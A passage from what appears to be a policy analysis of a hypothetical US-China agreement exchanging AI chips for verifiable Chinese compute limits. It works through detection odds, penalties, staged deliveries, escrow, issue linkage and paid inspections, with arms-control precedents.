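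China could make up for the doubt by promising more. At 90% confidence, it would have to promise a limit worth 111,000 H100e to offset the chips. At 50%, it would have to promise 200,000, and at 25%, 400,000. It would have to offer even more if a broken promise would leave Washington worse off than no deal, perhaps because Washington had slowed its own work in the meantime. If inspectors can confirm a limit on chips but nobody can confirm a limit on distillation, China gets more in return for the same restraint by offering the limit on chips. Both governments then have a reason to negotiate about hardware, even if they care more about software.

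But the chance that China complies is not fixed. It depends partly on whether cheating would pay. If China loses the gain when it is caught, and pays a penalty as well, it has no reason to cheat as long as

penalty ≥ gain from cheating × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

Suppose China could gain 100,000 H100e by cheating. Under the bargain itself, Washington could withhold at most the 100,000 H100e it has not yet delivered.

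| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, H100e | Would withholding the chips be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 100,000 | Just |
| 32% | 213,000 | No |
| 10% | 900,000 | No |
| 5% | 1.9 million | No |

These figures favor promises about hardware if China would gain equally from breaking any promise, but the gains may differ. If secret distillation would gain China only 10,000 H100e, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection falls to 90,000 H100e, and withholding the chips would be enough. A promise that China would gain little by breaking can therefore be a better trade for the chips than one that is easier to check.

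Good monitoring also does little to deter cheating without a penalty. If the United States had already delivered all the chips and was unwilling to raise tariffs, even a 90% chance of detection would not deter China. The 2020 trade deal had this weakness: China's shortfall was obvious, but Washington was slow to respond. Proposals for AI agreements often neglect penalties. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers detection but does not specify a response.

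### Deterrence with weak monitoring

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a mutual pause in frontier AI. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats without being caught gets 3.2, and if it is caught both go back to racing, which is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 or costs it 1.5, and the chance of detection that deters it is

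0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%

This is encouraging for promises that are hard to check, but a country that cheated despite the deterrent would still succeed 68% of the time at that level of monitoring. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, over three times the most that either country would pay for in the example. A government might accept a 32% chance that cheating fails if it were confident that its rival weighs costs and benefits, but it would not if it feared a reckless or mistaken rival.

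The penalty also has to be believable. Gan assumes that the other country would respond to cheating by resuming its own development, and shows that this makes sense only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk. The time to respond also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep building data centers. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years, which roughly doubles the monitoring needed. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or almost 32 months if its cost is halved. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the time to respond could shrink under a chip deal too, so monitoring that is adequate when the chips arrive may become inadequate before they wear out.

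A chip deal would also lack a safety incentive that helps sustain a mutual pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that if an agreement makes a catastrophe less likely, a country that abandons it gives up some of its own safety. Under the hypothetical bargain, only China would limit its computing, and it might see little benefit in doing so beyond the chips. The deal would therefore depend more heavily on the penalty.

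### Who loses if only hardware is traded

Governments have favored limits on countable assets before. Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit armies and air forces but did limit the construction of large warships. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring, since spies could count battleships under construction, so inspections weren't needed.

In the chip deal, the chips China receives count at full value, but Washington discounts any Chinese limits it cannot confirm. To get as many chips as it would without this discount, China would have to accept tighter limits or admit inspectors.

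The result would change if China delivered electrical transformers for American data centers and the United States promised in return not to use any unreleased model above a certain capability. American engineers could test the transformers, but Beijing could not test the models or even learn how many there were, so it would discount the American promise just as heavily. It would do the same with a promise to stop work on a particular algorithm. Washington would probably have to offer chips or limits on its data centers instead, because promises about its software would be worth very little to Beijing.

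Algorithms and unreleased models are poor things to trade because nobody can count them, but for the same reason they escape limits. A deal confined to hardware would restrict the chips and sites in which the United States leads, but not its algorithms or unreleased models. Whether that helps or hurts Washington depends on how the parties set the limit. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the American lead in total compute at roughly 10 to 1. At that ratio, if China has 1.8 million H100e, the United States has about 18 million. An equal cap of 5 million each would force American companies to switch off most of their chips, while China could nearly triple its own. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, and American developers could add to it by improving their software.

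NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that counting and capping works for weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as compute, factories and talent. It also argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it catches up. That is a good objection to equal caps, but it is less convincing against a limit that applies only to China. However, a country that believed it was catching up would be slow to accept such a limit.

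The deal would need separate rules for software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips and cap training, but it relies on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. Without software rules, Beijing could reasonably call the deal one-sided because it would leave out the American models that China knows least about. Washington could also call it one-sided for leaving out distillation.

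Each government is likely to demand strict verification where that suits it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including advantage over the rival. Research that Coe and Vaynman cite found that the United States favored limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A claim that an asset "cannot be verified" may therefore be both accurate and a way to keep that asset out of the deal.

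### Small steps, stoppable deliveries and escrow

Negotiators have several ways to trade a promise that is hard to check. The simplest is to divide the exchange into stages. The United States could deliver the chips in ten batches of 10,000, each after China had taken a step of its own. Suppose China could gain 10,000 H100e by cheating at any stage. After the first batch, it would risk losing the other 90,000, so a 10% chance of detection would deter it. After the ninth, only 10,000 would remain, so deterring it would take a 50% chance, and after the tenth the United States would have no chips left to withhold.

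Small steps therefore work best when neither side expects any of them to be the last. The current trade truce meets this condition because the two governments keep renewing it for short periods, so each can respond to the other's latest move. In November 2026 Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony and held back retaliation over new American chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). But chips are harder to take back than an export license, and a company keeps any model it has already trained on them.

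Washington can also make later batches conditional on a measurement. Phillips-Robins and Tan describe a proposal by Representative John Moolenaar to allow chip exports only while American compute is at least ten times China's. If the ratio started at exactly 10 to 1, the hypothetical delivery would lower it to about 9.5 to 1 and stop further sales until the ratio returned to 10 to 1. But Phillips-Robins and Tan think the present ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, so nobody can be sure whether it meets the threshold. They also warn that with an annual estimate, one error could lead to a whole year of orders being wrongly approved or blocked.

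A supplier that can stop deliveries also looks unreliable. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. By August Washington was granting licenses again in return for 15% of the revenue (Fortune, 2025). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. Beijing also discounts American promises. If it thought the remaining 90,000 chips had only a 50% chance of arriving, it would value them as 45,000 chips, and the chance of detection needed after the first batch would rise from 10% to 18%.

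Escrow could reassure both sides, because a third party would hold the chips until China had done its part. It worked in 1981, when the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The money could be paid out once Algeria, the mediator, certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Algeria only had to confirm a single, visible event, but China would have to keep to a computing limit over time. The parties would therefore have to choose a date to release the chips and accept that China might cheat afterwards. Chips also lose value in storage as better ones appear.

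AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s, six times the hypothetical delivery, were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. The chips were waiting for Beijing's permission, not held in escrow until China proved it had kept a promise. The backlog suggests that H200s would be weak collateral, because threatening to withhold chips puts little pressure on a government that is itself keeping most of them out.

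### Linkage, wider margins and paid access

If withholding chips is not a large enough penalty, the United States could link the deal to other issues. At a 10% chance of detection, China would need to have 900,000 H100e at stake, but the undelivered chips would account for at most 100,000. Washington would have to make up the rest with things China values more, such as lower tariffs. The September 2026 package already combined an AI dialogue with tariff cuts, although neither government said that one depended on the other.

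Linking AI limits to trade makes the penalty for a breach larger but often less believable. Washington would probably not end a trade truce and risk its supply of rare earths because Anthropic had found some suspicious accounts. A tariff dispute could also end an AI limit that China was keeping. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections followed by the suspension of market access, which would give Washington a proportionate response to a small breach. The two countries would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach.

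Wider margins are another way to handle uncertainty. The SALT II treaty of 1979 treated every missile of a type that a country had tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them, so nobody had to look inside the missiles. A similar rule for data centers could count every rack as holding Nvidia's efficient Blackwell chips. Horinger would then count as about 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and American monitors would need to know only its power. But China would use up its allowance 2.5 times as fast as its real compute justified. The rule would also encourage Huawei's customers to switch to smuggled Blackwells, since the agreement would already count them as having such chips.

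The United States could also offer chips in exchange for the right to inspect. Suppose inspections raised the chance that China kept a limit worth 150,000 H100e from 50% to 90%. The inspections would be worth 60,000 H100e to the United States, so it could offer another 20,000 H100e in chips for them and still gain 40,000.

The nearest precedent is the Cooperative Threat Reduction program of the 1990s, under which the United States paid former Soviet states to dismantle weapons and secure nuclear material, and could check how they used the equipment it supplied. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes a shift among many strong supporters of binding treaties toward such projects and voluntary transparency. Russia badly needed the money then, which China does not. Coe and Vaynman consider the budget for inspectors negligible next to the cost of an arms race. The main drawback of access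 is that inspectors might learn secrets, and 20,000 H100e may not be enough to make up for that, particularly if the Chinese military uses the same buildings.
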